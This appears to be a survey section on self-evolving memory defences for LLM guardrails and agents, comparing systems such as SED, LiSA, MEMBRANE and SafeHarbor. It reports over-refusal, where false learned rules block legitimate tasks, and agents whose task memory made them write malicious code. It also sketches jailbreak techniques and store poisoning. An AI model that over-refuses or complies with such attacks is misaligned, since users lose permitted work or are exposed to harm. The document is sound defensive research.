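The AgentDojo figure needs a caveat because accounts differ on how SED chose what to store. Le and colleagues say a model judge decides, without access to the benchmark's answers or attack labels. Noor and Jiang (2026), who worked with the released code in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, report that SED's AgentDojo evaluation used the benchmark's own security checker to decide which episodes to store.

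The checker is ordinary code that tests whether the attacker achieved their goal. It doesn't rely on interpreting a transcript, as a model would, so it can't misread one. The published success rate is also based on the checker's results, so the store would have been built using the same signal that later scored it.

If the published run worked this way, the 0.42% measures how well the rules work when the store receives every successful injection and nothing else. It doesn't measure how well SED works when it has to recognise those injections itself. A model judge could miss some successful attacks, and SED would then write no rules about them. The judge could also flag harmless episodes, as Noor and Jiang saw in a few cases, and the resulting rules could block legitimate work. Both the 0.42% and the 90% success rate on ordinary tasks may therefore overstate how well SED would perform with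 a model judge.

Noor and Jiang replaced the checker with SED's own judge. In a small test in AgentDojo's Slack environment, none of 60 injection attempts succeeded against an agent using a store built this way, while all six attempts succeeded against the same agent without a store. This suggests that SED can work without the checker. But 60 attempts are too few to confirm a success rate as low as 0.42%, because a true rate of up to about 6% could also produce no successes. The attempts also repeated the same six tasks and used a different agent, and Noor and Jiang did not rerun the full benchmark.

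It is safest to treat 0.42% as a result under favourable conditions until someone reruns the whole test with the model judge. Noor and Jiang's remark concerns only AgentDojo, so it is no reason to doubt the jailbreak results.

### Three other kinds of entry

SED stores rules about attacks. Other systems keep different things, and the choice affects what has to happen before they can learn.

| System | What it stores | When it writes | How it finds an entry |
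|---|---|---|---|
| SED | Rules with a scope, signs and responses | When the judge finds harm | Similarity between the request and the rule |
| AGrail | Safety checks for a type of action | Each time the agent is about to act | Similarity between actions |
| EchoSafe | Short safety insights | After every answer | Similarity of the text and image |
| SafetyMem | Attack patterns with examples, and procedural rules | Patterns from known attacks, rules from labelled mistakes | Similarity to the example attacks (all rules apply) |

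AGrail checks what an agent is about to do, so it can catch dangers that don't involve an attacker, such as overwriting a file. To find checks for similar actions, Luo and colleagues have a model restate each action in general terms, both in plain language and as a command. The search uses both versions, but the guardrail receives only the plain-language one, so that file names and other details of an old command don't affect its output.

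AGrail's formal objective is to bring its stored checks as close as possible to an ideal set for each action. Nobody can observe that ideal set, so two copies of one model repeatedly revise the checks to approach it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, AGrail stopped every prompt injection in Luo and colleagues' own test of agents that operate a computer, and blocked 4.4% of legitimate actions. However, EIA, an attack that hides malicious elements in web pages, still succeeded 17% of the time on average.

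*SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps two stores. Each entry in the first, called semantic memory, contains a type of attack, an explanation and a list of actual attacks of that type. The system compares a new prompt with the stored attacks, and when one is close enough, it gives the model an abstract description of that attack's pattern to reason with.

SafetyMem's second store holds rules for analysing a request, each with a name, a rationale, objectives and actions. It is called "episodic memory", though SED uses that term for saved transcripts. When SafetyMem misclassifies a labelled prompt, it uses a model call to revise or add a rule, then retries the prompt until it classifies it correctly or runs out of attempts. When it blocks an attack, it writes harder versions and learns from any that succeed, so it can find weaknesses without waiting for an attacker to expose them.

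SafetyMem depends more on outside material than SED does. Wang, Ni and colleagues built its stores from 858 known jailbreaks and 300 benign prompts, all labelled. Average attack success, which had ranged from 14% to 27% across six models, fell to 0.02% or 0.03%. Two simpler defences also kept the average below 0.4% on every model, so the test was too easy to show much of an advantage. The test included DAN, a family of role-play jailbreaks, and the researchers had built the memory partly from templates in a DAN collection, although they removed any overlapping prompts.

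EchoSafe, introduced in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), has the simplest entries. It is designed for models that read images as well as text. After each answer, the model reviews the image, the question and its own response, then writes a safety insight of at most 50 words. No judge has to find a failure first. If the request was harmless, the model writes an insight to help it recognise similar requests as safe, which SED never does. For the next request, EchoSafe retrieves the three insights whose original text and image are most similar to those of the new request.

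Zhang and colleagues tested EchoSafe on pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite intent, such as one about evading taxes and one about reducing them legally. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones. EchoSafe raised the average score of Qwen-2.5-VL, a 7B model, from about 34 to 87.9 out of 100.

On another benchmark, EchoSafe made the same model far too cautious when it acted as an agent in a physical setting. The share of unsafe situations it handled correctly rose from 0.5% to 91.6%, but the share of safe situations it handled correctly fell from 100% to 39.2%. Writing insights about harmless requests evidently doesn't always prevent over-refusal.

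### Does abstraction matter, or is recall enough?

All four systems use model calls to turn experience into something more general. A system could use fewer calls by saving the old episodes and showing the model the most similar ones. Two sets of experiments test how much generalizing helps.

Le and colleagues added the parts of SED's memory one at a time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first version only retrieved past attacks that had succeeded, the second turned them into rules, and the third also organised the rules into a tree.

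| Attack success | No memory | Recall of past attacks | Rules added | Tree added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 42.3% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| RedCode | 95.6% | 25.6% | 13.7% | 11.3% |

Recall alone accounts for 70% to 83% of the total drop in successful attacks. Writing and organising rules then removes 56% to 60% of the attacks that still succeed, so an operator who used only recall would face more than twice as many successful attacks as one who did both.

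The split is approximate. Recall was added first, so its measured gain includes attacks that either method could have stopped. SED also saves each attack with the judge's diagnosis, and if the recalled text included that diagnosis, recall already involved some abstraction. The tree's contribution ranges from 2.4 points on RedCode to 10.3 on AutoDAN-Turbo.

There is also no test of the preamble alone, or of the preamble with irrelevant rules. Le and colleagues argue that a longer prompt cannot explain the gains, because abstraction makes the added text more compact while attack success keeps falling. The argument about length is reasonable, but the gains could still come from reminding the model to think about safety. SAGE, the fixed prompt that told models to check for hidden harm, greatly reduced attack success without any memory.

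EchoSafe's results allow a rough estimate of that effect, because Zhang and colleagues tested two fixed safety prompts (FigStep and AdaShield) on the same model and requests. The first three scores below are averages over the benchmark's six categories of harm.

| What the model had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 34 |
| FigStep's fixed safety prompt | 61 |
| AdaShield's fixed safety prompt | 71 |
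| Raw question-and-answer pairs from memory | 76.9 |
| Insights chosen at random | 80.8 |
| Insights chosen by similarity | 87.9 |

A fixed prompt with no memory closes half to two-thirds of the gap between the undefended score and the full system's. Adding raw pairs raises the score a little more. Replacing those pairs with insights adds another 11 points, which roughly halves the remaining gap to a perfect score. Abstraction produced a similar improvement in SED, though on a different kind of model and with a different measure.

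Abstraction makes a bigger difference to the quality of the answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each answer from 0 to 5, where a bare refusal of a harmful request gets 1 and a refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative gets 5. The average was about 1.5 without a defence, 2.1 with raw pairs and 3.5 with insights. Raw pairs apparently helped the model decide when to refuse but helped it much less in explaining why. Zhang and colleagues also point out that raw pairs can contain unsafe answers, which the model might repeat.

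EchoSafe scored only 7 points lower with random insights than with similar ones, which suggests that careful lookup matters less than one might expect. However, EchoSafe normally starts with an empty memory for each category of harm. If the random test did the same, a question about fraud would still have drawn insights about fraud. Drawing at random from a store that covers every topic could work much worse.

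A store that has stopped learning can also still protect an agent. Le and colleagues let SED learn from the first 100 harmful requests in a stream, then froze the store while X-Teaming continued to attack. The agent was GLM-5.2, so the figures don't match those for DeepSeek. Over the whole stream, attack success was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen store and 9.4% with a store that kept learning. The rules learned early therefore provided about 70% of the reduction achieved by continued learning, even though the attacker could still adapt.

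However, the frozen store faced the same attacker on the same benchmark, as did the version of SED that only recalled past attacks. These tests probably favour recall, because old records are most useful when new attacks closely resemble them. Abstract rules should have a greater advantage against unfamiliar attacks, provided they are general enough to apply. Neither set of experiments tests this, and Le and colleagues expect SED to be less effective when an attack differs substantially from past failures.

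## How is noise kept out of the store?

Every store described so far draws on episodes that a judge, a benchmark or a person marked as failures. Some of those marks are wrong, and even a correct one can lead to a bad rule. In this section, noise means content that makes later decisions worse but that nobody planted. It takes at least five forms.

- **Wrong labels.** A user reports that the guardrail should have allowed a request, but the refusal was right.
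- **Lessons tied to one wording.** If the writer had copied "ballot dumps" into the Developer Mode rule as a required sign, the rule would have missed the next jailbreak.
- **Duplicates.** Two entries give the same lesson in different words. Both take up space in the prompt, and together they can make the lesson look better supported than it is.
- **Contradictions.** Two entries give opposite advice about similar requests. One may be wrong, or both may be right and differ over a detail that neither mentions.
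- **Rules that fit too few cases.** One complaint about one email becomes a rule about all emails.

The majority vote in SGASA removes some random labelling mistakes, but it doesn't catch a rule that generalises too far from a correct label. The systems below are designed to catch more errors, either by waiting for evidence before using a rule or by writing exceptions into it.

### LiSA: broad rules and local ones

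Kim and colleagues designed LiSA for guardrails whose decisions depend on local customs, such as which client details one coworker may pass to another. The guardrail is a small model that never changes. Users report some of its mistakes. At the end of each day, a larger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reads that day's reports and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending either "allow" or "refuse". One rule is that sharing general or public information is appropriate even for professionals in confidential roles.

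Ordinary code merges duplicate rules. It groups rules with similar embeddings, keeps the wording of the most central one and adds up the evidence for the whole group. No model rewrites the merged rule, so merging can't introduce a new mistake in the text.

Broad rules tend to fail where similar cases need different decisions. Suppose a rule covers a fraction $P$ of all requests, and the guardrail ought to refuse a share $\eta$ of those. If the rule gives one decision for all of them, the errors that a finer rule could remove amount to at most

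$$P \cdot \min(\eta,\, 1-\eta)$$

of all requests. For a rule that covers 10% of requests, 30% of which need the opposite decision, that is 3% of all requests. If every covered request needs the same decision, there is nothing to gain from splitting the rule.

LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar reported cases that contain both labels. For each group, code finds the details that differ between the allowed and refused cases and turns them into narrow local rules, so contradictory reports help locate the boundary between the two. One group concerned sharing that a friend had attended a lecture, which was fine if the lecture was an ordinary public talk but not if it was a fringe event.

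### How much evidence does a rule need?

A broad rule stays out of the prompt until it has enough evidence. LiSA counts supports $s$ and contradictions $c$ for each rule, and treats the rule's true accuracy $\theta$ as unknown. It starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), under which every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The counts then update this to

$$\theta \mid s,c \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)$$

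The confidence score is the 5th percentile of this distribution, and the rule may enter the prompt only if

$$Q_{0.05}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big) \ge 0.55$$

Given the model's assumptions, there must be at least a 95% probability that the rule is right more than 55% of the time. With no contradictions, the 5th percentile is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, so the effect of more evidence is easy to calculate.

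| Supports | Contradictions | Observed accuracy | Lower bound | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.37 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.56 | Yes |

A rule that was right 2 times out of 2 and one that was right 20 times out of 20 both have an observed accuracy of 100%, but the lower bound is higher for the second. It is also higher for a rule with 15 supports and 5 contradictions than for one with 4 supports and no contradictions.

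The formal guarantee is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a passing rule has an expected error of at most $(1-0.55)+0.05$, or 50%, the same as a coin toss. Typical rules should do much better. With five supports and no contradictions, the expected accuracy is 6/7, or about 86%.

Operators can set separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse, for example by requiring more evidence before a rule can allow the release of private data. Kim and colleagues didn't show that separate thresholds reliably control how often the model wrongly allows or wrongly refuses, because most surviving rules in their tests soon had enough evidence to pass any sensible threshold.

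The counts are cruder than the formula. A new rule gets one support for every report in the day's batch that has the same label as the rule, and one contradiction for every other report. The described procedure doesn't check whether a report concerns the same subject as the rule. If the guardrail made eight mistakes in a day and seven were wrongful refusals, every "allow" rule written that evening would start with seven supports and one contradiction, enough to enter the prompt at once. The count therefore partly measures which kind of mistake the guardrail made more often that day. Merging two similar rules from the same batch can inflate the count further, because the same reports would be counted twice.

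Later evidence is also one-sided because, in the experiments, the guardrail receives feedback only when it makes a mistake. So a rule apparently gains no support when it leads to a correct decision.

### What happens when users are wrong?

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment on AgentHarm and on two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, which include deliberately ambiguous cases. The guardrail received 50 requests a day for ten days on the privacy benchmarks, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. After each day, it learned the correct labels for the requests it had got wrong. The researchers then tested it on requests from scenarios it hadn't seen.

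The researchers compared LiSA with AGrail and two other memory systems, which they adapted to the task. Synapse stores corrected cases and shows the guardrail the ones most similar to the current case. ReasoningBank turns mistakes into general written lessons but has no local rules or evidence threshold. To simulate bad reports, the researchers randomly flipped some of the reported labels.

The scores below are macro-F1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, averaged over the three benchmarks. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each decision ("allow" and "refuse"), then averages the two scores, so a perfect guardrail gets 1.

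| System | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Guardrail alone | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

General lessons work better than stored cases when the reports are correct, as they did in the tests of SED and EchoSafe, but worse when 20% of the labels are flipped. A wrongly labelled case in Synapse mostly affects the guardrail's decisions on requests that closely match it, whereas a lesson that ReasoningBank draws from the same case can affect decisions on many different requests.

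At 20% noise, LiSA keeps about 69% of its improvement over the bare guardrail, while ReasoningBank keeps about a third. Most of LiSA's resilience comes from the evidence threshold. Removing it lowered LiSA's score at 20% noise from 0.917 to 0.854, roughly the same as ReasoningBank's. A threshold on observed accuracy, which treats one success out of one as perfect, gave 0.883.

When reports are correct, removing the threshold lowers the average score only from 0.962 to 0.959, although results vary about twice as much between runs. Removing the local rules has a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.931. An operator with very reliable reports would therefore gain mainly from the local rules, but would need the threshold if the reports were unreliable.

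Random flips are the easiest kind of wrong label to filter out. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that five reports are all wrong is about 1 in 3,000. But if a whole department misunderstands the privacy policy, its members could submit five identical wrong reports, and LiSA would count them as five pieces of evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, but they did not test this.

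The evidence threshold doesn't apply to the local rules, which leaves them vulnerable to noise. Kim and colleagues exempt them because a threshold would tend to hide rules from exactly the places where labels conflict. But a group needs only one case of each label to count as a conflict, so one wrong report beside one right report can create a false boundary. The guardrail receives the counts for each local rule and may give less weight to a weak one, and the scores at 20% noise already include any damage from false boundaries.

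### MEMBRANE: writing the exception into the rule

LiSA holds back a broad rule until there is evidence for it. MEMBRANE can use an entry straight after the failure that produced it, so it needs another safeguard against rules that generalise too far. For this, Choi and colleagues use contrastive entries, which state when to block a request and when to allow a similar-looking one.

An entry records the attacker's technique, the action requested and the harm intended. It also lists conditions that together justify a refusal, and describes similar requests that the guard should let through. For example, an entry about persuasive requests for weapons blocks requests for operational detail that are framed as fiction or academic work, but allows a request to brainstorm defensive safety protocols. For agents, an entry can also describe the attempted action in general terms and state when that action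 is safe.

The planner decides what to do with a new interaction based on whether the guard made a mistake and what the store already covers.

- It **creates** an entry if none of the retrieved entries covers the pattern.
- It **updates** an entry that covers the pattern but needs sharper conditions. After a successful jailbreak it strengthens the blocking side, and after a wrongful refusal it broadens the allowing side.
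- It **deletes** an entry that misled the guard.
- It **skips** the interaction if an existing entry already covers it well enough.

A new jailbreak that uses a familiar technique therefore usually leads to a revised entry instead of a near-copy. If the planner misses a duplicate, the code can still reject the new entry when its embedding is within a cosine distance of 0.15 of an existing one. Neither step counts evidence as LiSA does, so a single interaction can be enough to rewrite or delete an entry.

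Choi and colleagues built the HarmBench store from 80 harmful requests, each paired with a benign one, then froze it for the main tests. Across six jailbreak methods, MEMBRANE let through between 0% and 22.3% of harmful requests and refused between 2.9% and 6.1% of benign ones. GuardReasoner, a similarly sized classifier trained for the task, let through 7.8% to 60.6% and refused about 7%. MEMBRANE had the highest F1 (the harmonic mean from the first section) against all six methods. Its lead on AutoDAN-Turbo was only 0.9 points, which is too small to mean much with 320 requests of each kind.

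It also ranked first against all six methods on AgentHarm, with F1 scores from 60.5 to 93.0. It scored lowest on persuasion and iterative rewriting, where the disguised request reads like a coherent, ordinary one.

### Do the exceptions do the work?

Choi and colleagues also added MEMBRANE's parts one at a time. The figures below average the six jailbreak methods and the original, undisguised requests.

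| What the guard has | HarmBench: attacks let through | HarmBench: benign refused | AgentHarm: attacks let through | AgentHarm: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests with verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Structured one-sided entries | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Two-sided criteria added | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
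| Harmful and benign requests paired | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Relevance check added | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

One-sided entries stop far more attacks than raw examples do, but they also cause many more wrongful refusals. Adding a place for exceptions to each entry barely reduces these refusals, and on AgentHarm it slightly increases them. Wrongful refusals fall more when the model writing the entries sees a real benign request beside each harmful one. To state an exception, a model evidently needs an example of a request the rule would wrongly block.

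Exceptions can weaken protection somewhat. In a separate test on AgentHarm, removing the two-sided criteria from the complete system raised benign refusals from 6.3% to 20.5% but also cut successful attacks from 25.9% to 19.4%. Some harmful requests presumably resemble the allowed cases closely enough to get through.

Filing entries by technique is meant to keep lessons from being tied to one wording. To test this, Choi and colleagues built a store from one jailbreak method and used it against the others. On HarmBench, it scored an average F1 of 80.8 against the unfamiliar methods and 92.8 against the method it was built from. They describe this as retaining 87% of performance. But a guard with no memory scores about 60.5, so the store kept closer to 60% of its improvement over that baseline.

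On AgentHarm, the transferred store scored 69.5, compared with 71.5 for a guard with no memory. This suggests that lessons from one kind of attack gave agents little or no overall protection against the others, despite a reported retention rate of 88%. The two averages may not cover exactly the same tests, so the lower score doesn't show that the store did harm.

### Where the benign partners come from

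HarmBench has no benign counterparts to its harmful requests, so Choi and colleagues created them with Qwen3-235B, the same model that generated the attacks. For each harmful request, the model wrote a request similar in topic and style that a guard should answer.

Three of the researchers independently checked 100 of the 320 partners used for testing. Three partners were each rated harmful by one researcher, and the other 97 by none. All 100 sounded like plausible requests. Two other language models scored all 320, and the one that agreed more often with the researchers matched their verdict on 99% of the sample.

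So the labels are probably sound, but the requests are easy. The partners averaged 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how harmful a request looks. MEMBRANE's low refusal rate on HarmBench therefore mostly reflects ordinary requests, not harmless ones that sound alarming.

Two outside benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, are harder because they consist largely of such alarming but harmless requests. On XSTest, MEMBRANE wrongly refused 16.0% of harmless requests without the store and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the store cut wrongful refusals from 56.9% to 33.5%. MEMBRANE still blocked about 90% of the plainly harmful requests in XSTest. This is good evidence that contrastive entries help beyond the researchers' own benign requests, although refusing a third of the harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard would be a serious problem in practice. LlamaGuard-3 refused only 18.7% of those harmless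 requests, but it also blocked fewer of the harmful requests in XSTest, at 82%.

In another experiment, MEMBRANE kept learning while it faced a jailbreak method missing from its initial store. A separate reviewer model supplied the verdicts without seeing the benchmark's labels. On HarmBench, replacing those verdicts with the true labels changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points for any method, so MEMBRANE doesn't seem to need perfect labels. Learning lowered attack success in all 12 tests, but the refusal rate on benign requests rose in 11 of them. The most extreme case was persuasion attacks on AgentHarm, where attack success fell from 73.9% to 34.5% and benign refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

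Every harmful request in the experiments came with a benign partner prepared in advance. Real attackers don't provide one, so a deployed system would have to write the partner itself, which Choi and colleagues leave for future work. The ablation suggests this step matters a great deal, since nearly all of the reduction in wrongful refusals came from the pairing.

### SafeHarbor: exceptions written in advance

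*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), one of the defences that Le and colleagues compared with SED, avoids the missing-partner problem by writing its rules before deployment. It starts from AgentAlign, a labelled dataset with 4,956 harmful and 13,793 benign examples. A model rewrites the harmful examples as stronger attacks by splitting the goal into innocent-looking steps, presenting the request as an urgent debugging check, or adding an educational or hypothetical story. For each attack, the system finds the three most similar benign examples. A model then writes a prohibition from the attack and an exemption from the benign examples.

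The rules go into a tree of clusters. If an attack is unlike every existing cluster, it starts a new one. Otherwise, the system chooses between adding a separate rule to the nearest cluster and refining the closest existing rule. It does this by calculating how much the new attack would raise the cluster's entropy, a measure of how evenly spread its members' similarity weights are:

$$\Delta I = H(C \cup \{z\}) - H(C)$$

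Liu and colleagues intend a large increase in entropy to signal a new kind of attack that deserves its own rule. The formula doesn't obviously work that way, because it gives less weight to attacks that are less similar to the centre of the cluster. A cluster with two equally weighted members has an entropy of 1 bit. Adding a third member of equal weight raises the entropy by 0.58 bits, while adding an outlier with a tenth of the weight raises it by only 0.23. The more unusual attack is therefore less likely to get its own rule. The code may differ from the printed formula, and the tree as a whole clearly helped in their tests.

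With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, SafeHarbor refused 89.2% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks and 9.1% of its benign ones. Without the exemptions, it refused 94.3% and 25.0%. As in MEMBRANE, protection falls slightly, but there are far fewer wrongful refusals. Undefended GPT-4o refused 58.0% of the harmful tasks and half of the benign ones. Adding SafeHarbor raised harmful refusals to 93.2% and halved benign refusals.

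The exemptions work less well on some models. With Qwen3-32B, benign refusals rose from 1.1% to 17.6%, and the score on benign tasks fell from 82.1% to 65.7%. Le and colleagues found a similar loss with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A system can also retrieve the wrong rule, in which case even a perfectly written exemption doesn't help. A model judged 25.8% of the material that SafeHarbor retrieved to be irrelevant noise, compared with 78.1% for a standard RAG system.

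### Trying a memory to see if it works

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, a system built to improve reasoning and coding, not safety. Like LiSA, BEAM weighs evidence with a Beta distribution, which distinguishes a memory that worked the one time it was used from one that worked 97 times out of 100. LiSA's formula would give these two memories lower bounds of 0.22 and 0.925.

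LiSA keeps one score for each broad rule, regardless of the request. BEAM trains a small model to predict the distribution from both the current task and the stored memory, because advice can be good in one setting and bad in another. For instance, a recursive search may work on a small programming problem but run out of memory on a large one.

BEAM also tries to work out which memory deserves the credit. After completing a task with several memories in the prompt, it repeats the task without each of them in turn. If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the contribution of memory $i$ is

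$$A_i = R_{\text{all}} - R_{\text{without } i}$$

A value of 1 means the task succeeded only with that memory, and −1 means the memory caused a failure. BEAM combines this value with the overall success of the runs that included the memory, then uses the result to train its predictions. LiSA doesn't test whether a rule affected the decision. When a rule is in the prompt and a user reports a mistake, LiSA checks only whether the rule's label agrees with the label the user reported.

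The systems differ most in how they treat uncertainty. BEAM draws a random score from each memory's distribution and selects the memories with the highest scores, a method called Thompson sampling. A memory with little evidence has a wide distribution, so it occasionally scores high enough to be tried. With distributions based on the counts above, the memory with one success would outscore the one with 97 successes about 8% of the time, whereas LiSA would leave the memory with one success out of the prompt.

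In mathematics, those trials do little harm. BEAM raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash across five benchmarks from 48.2% to 53.4%, while the best competing memory system reached 49.5%. In a guardrail, however, trying an untested "allow" rule could release somebody's medical records. LiSA's cautious approach makes more sense there, but a good rule that never reaches the prompt can't be tested in use. An operator could perhaps run such rules in the background and record which decisions they would have changed, without applying them. Xu and colleagues tested their method of assigning credit only on tasks with known answers, so we don't yet know whether it works for safety decisions.

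### What each filter needs, and what it misses

None of these filters works from the model's own judgment alone.

| System | What it needs from outside | Errors it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| LiSA | Users' reports with the correct decision | Mistakes that users share, and failures that nobody reports |
| MEMBRANE | A verdict on each interaction and a benign partner for each harmful request | Wrong verdicts that produce well-formed entries, and legitimate uses unlike the partners |
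| SafeHarbor | A large labelled set of harmful and benign examples | Attacks and legitimate uses that the dataset lacks |
| BEAM | A known answer for each task, and repeated runs | Harm that the task score doesn't measure |

Unreported failures may be the hardest of these to deal with. Users have a reason to complain when a legitimate request is refused, but not when their jailbreak works. In LiSA's simulation, the guardrail received reports of all its mistakes in both directions, but real reports could be mostly about wrongful refusals. Since every report with the same label counts as support for a new rule, "allow" rules would then pass the threshold easily, while "refuse" rules would lack the evidence to pass.

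A leak of private data is a partial exception, because the person affected may notice and complain. For jailbreaks, a judge like SED's could supply the missing reports. SED learns from successful attacks but not from wrongful refusals, so the judge and the reports might complement each other. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested that combination.

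## What happens when the model stores the wrong lesson?

LiSA's evidence threshold and MEMBRANE's exceptions catch some false lessons, but others will get through. A false lesson can be hard to remove because it changes the behaviour that would have exposed it. It can arise without an attacker if the judge misreads a legitimate task.

### How a false lesson survives

Le and colleagues give an example from SED. Some of AgentHarm's legitimate tasks include a step that looks criminal on its own, such as paying an investigator through a .onion service on the anonymous Tor network. The judge marked these episodes as harmful, the writer turned them into rules, and the rules then blocked similar legitimate tasks.

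Once a rule makes the agent wrongly refuse, SED is unlikely to detect the mistake, because it stores nothing from refused episodes. The refusals may even count in the rule's favour. SED is set to refine a rule if its success rate is below 40% after at least five uses. If any episode in which the judge finds no harm counts as a success, a rule that makes the agent refuse everything would have a 100% success rate.

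Systems that learn from every episode have a further problem, a loop that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the software saves a record of that behaviour, and a later model call draws the same faulty rule from the record. Suppose an agent has a rule against opening attachments from outside the company. Its records will contain many tasks finished without opening one, and a later model call could conclude from them that attachments are best left alone. Deleting the original rule would not change those records.

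SED avoids much of this loop by writing rules only from episodes that the judge marks as harmful. But its false rules are more likely to remain because nothing contradicts them.

### Would the writer notice the judge's mistake?

Turning a false verdict into a rule takes two model calls, so the writer could in principle notice what the judge got wrong. Let $e$ be the chance that the judge marks a legitimate episode as harmful, and $m$ the chance that the writer then fails to notice. The chance that a legitimate episode produces a false rule is

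$$e \times m$$

If $e$ is 2% and the writer misses one such error in ten ($m = 0.1$), only 0.2% of legitimate episodes produce false rules. But if the same model is both judge and writer, and it treats any payment through Tor as a crime, the writer will probably agree with the judge. Then $m$ will be close to 1, and the rate will stay near 2%.

SED's writer is a weak check on the verdict in any case, because it is told that the assistant in the transcripts "was jailbroken or produced harmful output" and asked to write rules that would have prevented this. If the agent runs on the same model as the writer, it may treat the false rule as plausible and apply it readily.

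However, the same model won't necessarily make the same mistake when given different instructions. Ding and colleagues found that models often flagged a jailbreak as harmful when asked to judge it, even though they had answered it unsafely in a separate call.

Neither SED study measured how often the judge and the writer share a mistake. Le and colleagues did not test a better judge. Noor and Jiang used one DeepSeek model as both judge and writer, and left the effect of changing it to future work. Choi and colleagues came closer when they gave MEMBRANE the true labels, which made little difference on HarmBench. But that test measured the total effect of wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the writer tended to repeat them. It also paired each harmful request with a benign one, whereas most agents will receive far more legitimate requests than harmful ones.

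### How a good judge can fill a store with false lessons

An invented example shows why that proportion matters. Suppose a workplace agent completes 10,000 episodes that are sensitive but legitimate, such as password resets and payments to new suppliers. In another 100 episodes it does something harmful. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate episodes and catches 90% of the harmful ones, so it admits 200 false lessons and 90 true ones. The false share is

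$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.02}{10{,}000 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.90} = \frac{200}{290} \approx 69\%$$

The same judge would look excellent on a benchmark with 100 episodes of each kind, where it would admit 2 false lessons and 90 true ones. To keep false lessons to 10% of those it admits in the workplace, it could flag no more than 0.1% of the legitimate episodes.

SED's real error rates may be quite different from those in the example. In its run on coding tasks, the judge marked 96 of 1,424 episodes as harmful. With the example's error rates, about 27 of those would be false alarms, even though the stream contained many attacks.

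SED merges similar rules, so there would be fewer false rules than false lessons, but not necessarily less damage. Two hundred false alarms about payments to new suppliers might become a single rule that could block every such payment. An evidence threshold like LiSA's would not catch this mistake, because the judge would keep repeating it.

### False alarms in SED

Noor and Jiang saw this kind of error when they ran SED with its own judge on harmless scenarios. The judge sometimes flagged an agent for adding an internal colleague, summarising a restricted channel for a user who had access to it, or making a legitimate change to a data field. These false alarms can then lead to restrictive rules, just as real attacks do. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning. They did not measure how often it happens, so their finding does not show how serious the problem is.

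This problem doesn't affect every store. In the main experiment, an agent with an ordinary SED store completed all 50 attempts at legitimate tasks, which involved inviting people or adding them to channels.

Le and colleagues measured how SED affects legitimate work on AgentHarm. They first had SED learn from the harmful tasks, where it derived 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes. They then froze the store and gave the agent the benign tasks. The agent scored 64.7%, compared with 66.9% without a store, and its over-refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.1%. When SED kept learning on the benign tasks, the agent scored 63.1%.

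The frozen store's rules came from tasks that really were harmful, so its 2.2-point loss comes from applying them too widely. Le and colleagues attribute the further 1.6-point drop to false lessons like the one about the investigator. Some of that small drop could be chance, since even the undefended agent's score differed by 0.4 points between their main comparison (67.3%) and this one (66.9%).

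The increase in refusals was even smaller on WildJailbreak, where the agent refused 10 of 250 benign prompts with a frozen store of 40 rules and 6 without it.

A loss of two to four points may be acceptable for the protection SED provides. But both benchmarks are short, and months of mostly legitimate work would create many more chances for false lessons to be stored.

### When task memory makes an agent less safe

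SED's false lessons are safety rules that make the agent too cautious. Most research on faulty self-written memory instead concerns task memory, the advice an agent keeps to do its job better. Mistakes in task memory can make the agent not cautious enough.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and write down useful strategies. They then asked it for malicious code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without them, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies may have pushed the agent towards finishing whatever task it received. However, the comparison was with an empty memory, so some of the effect could come from the longer prompt.

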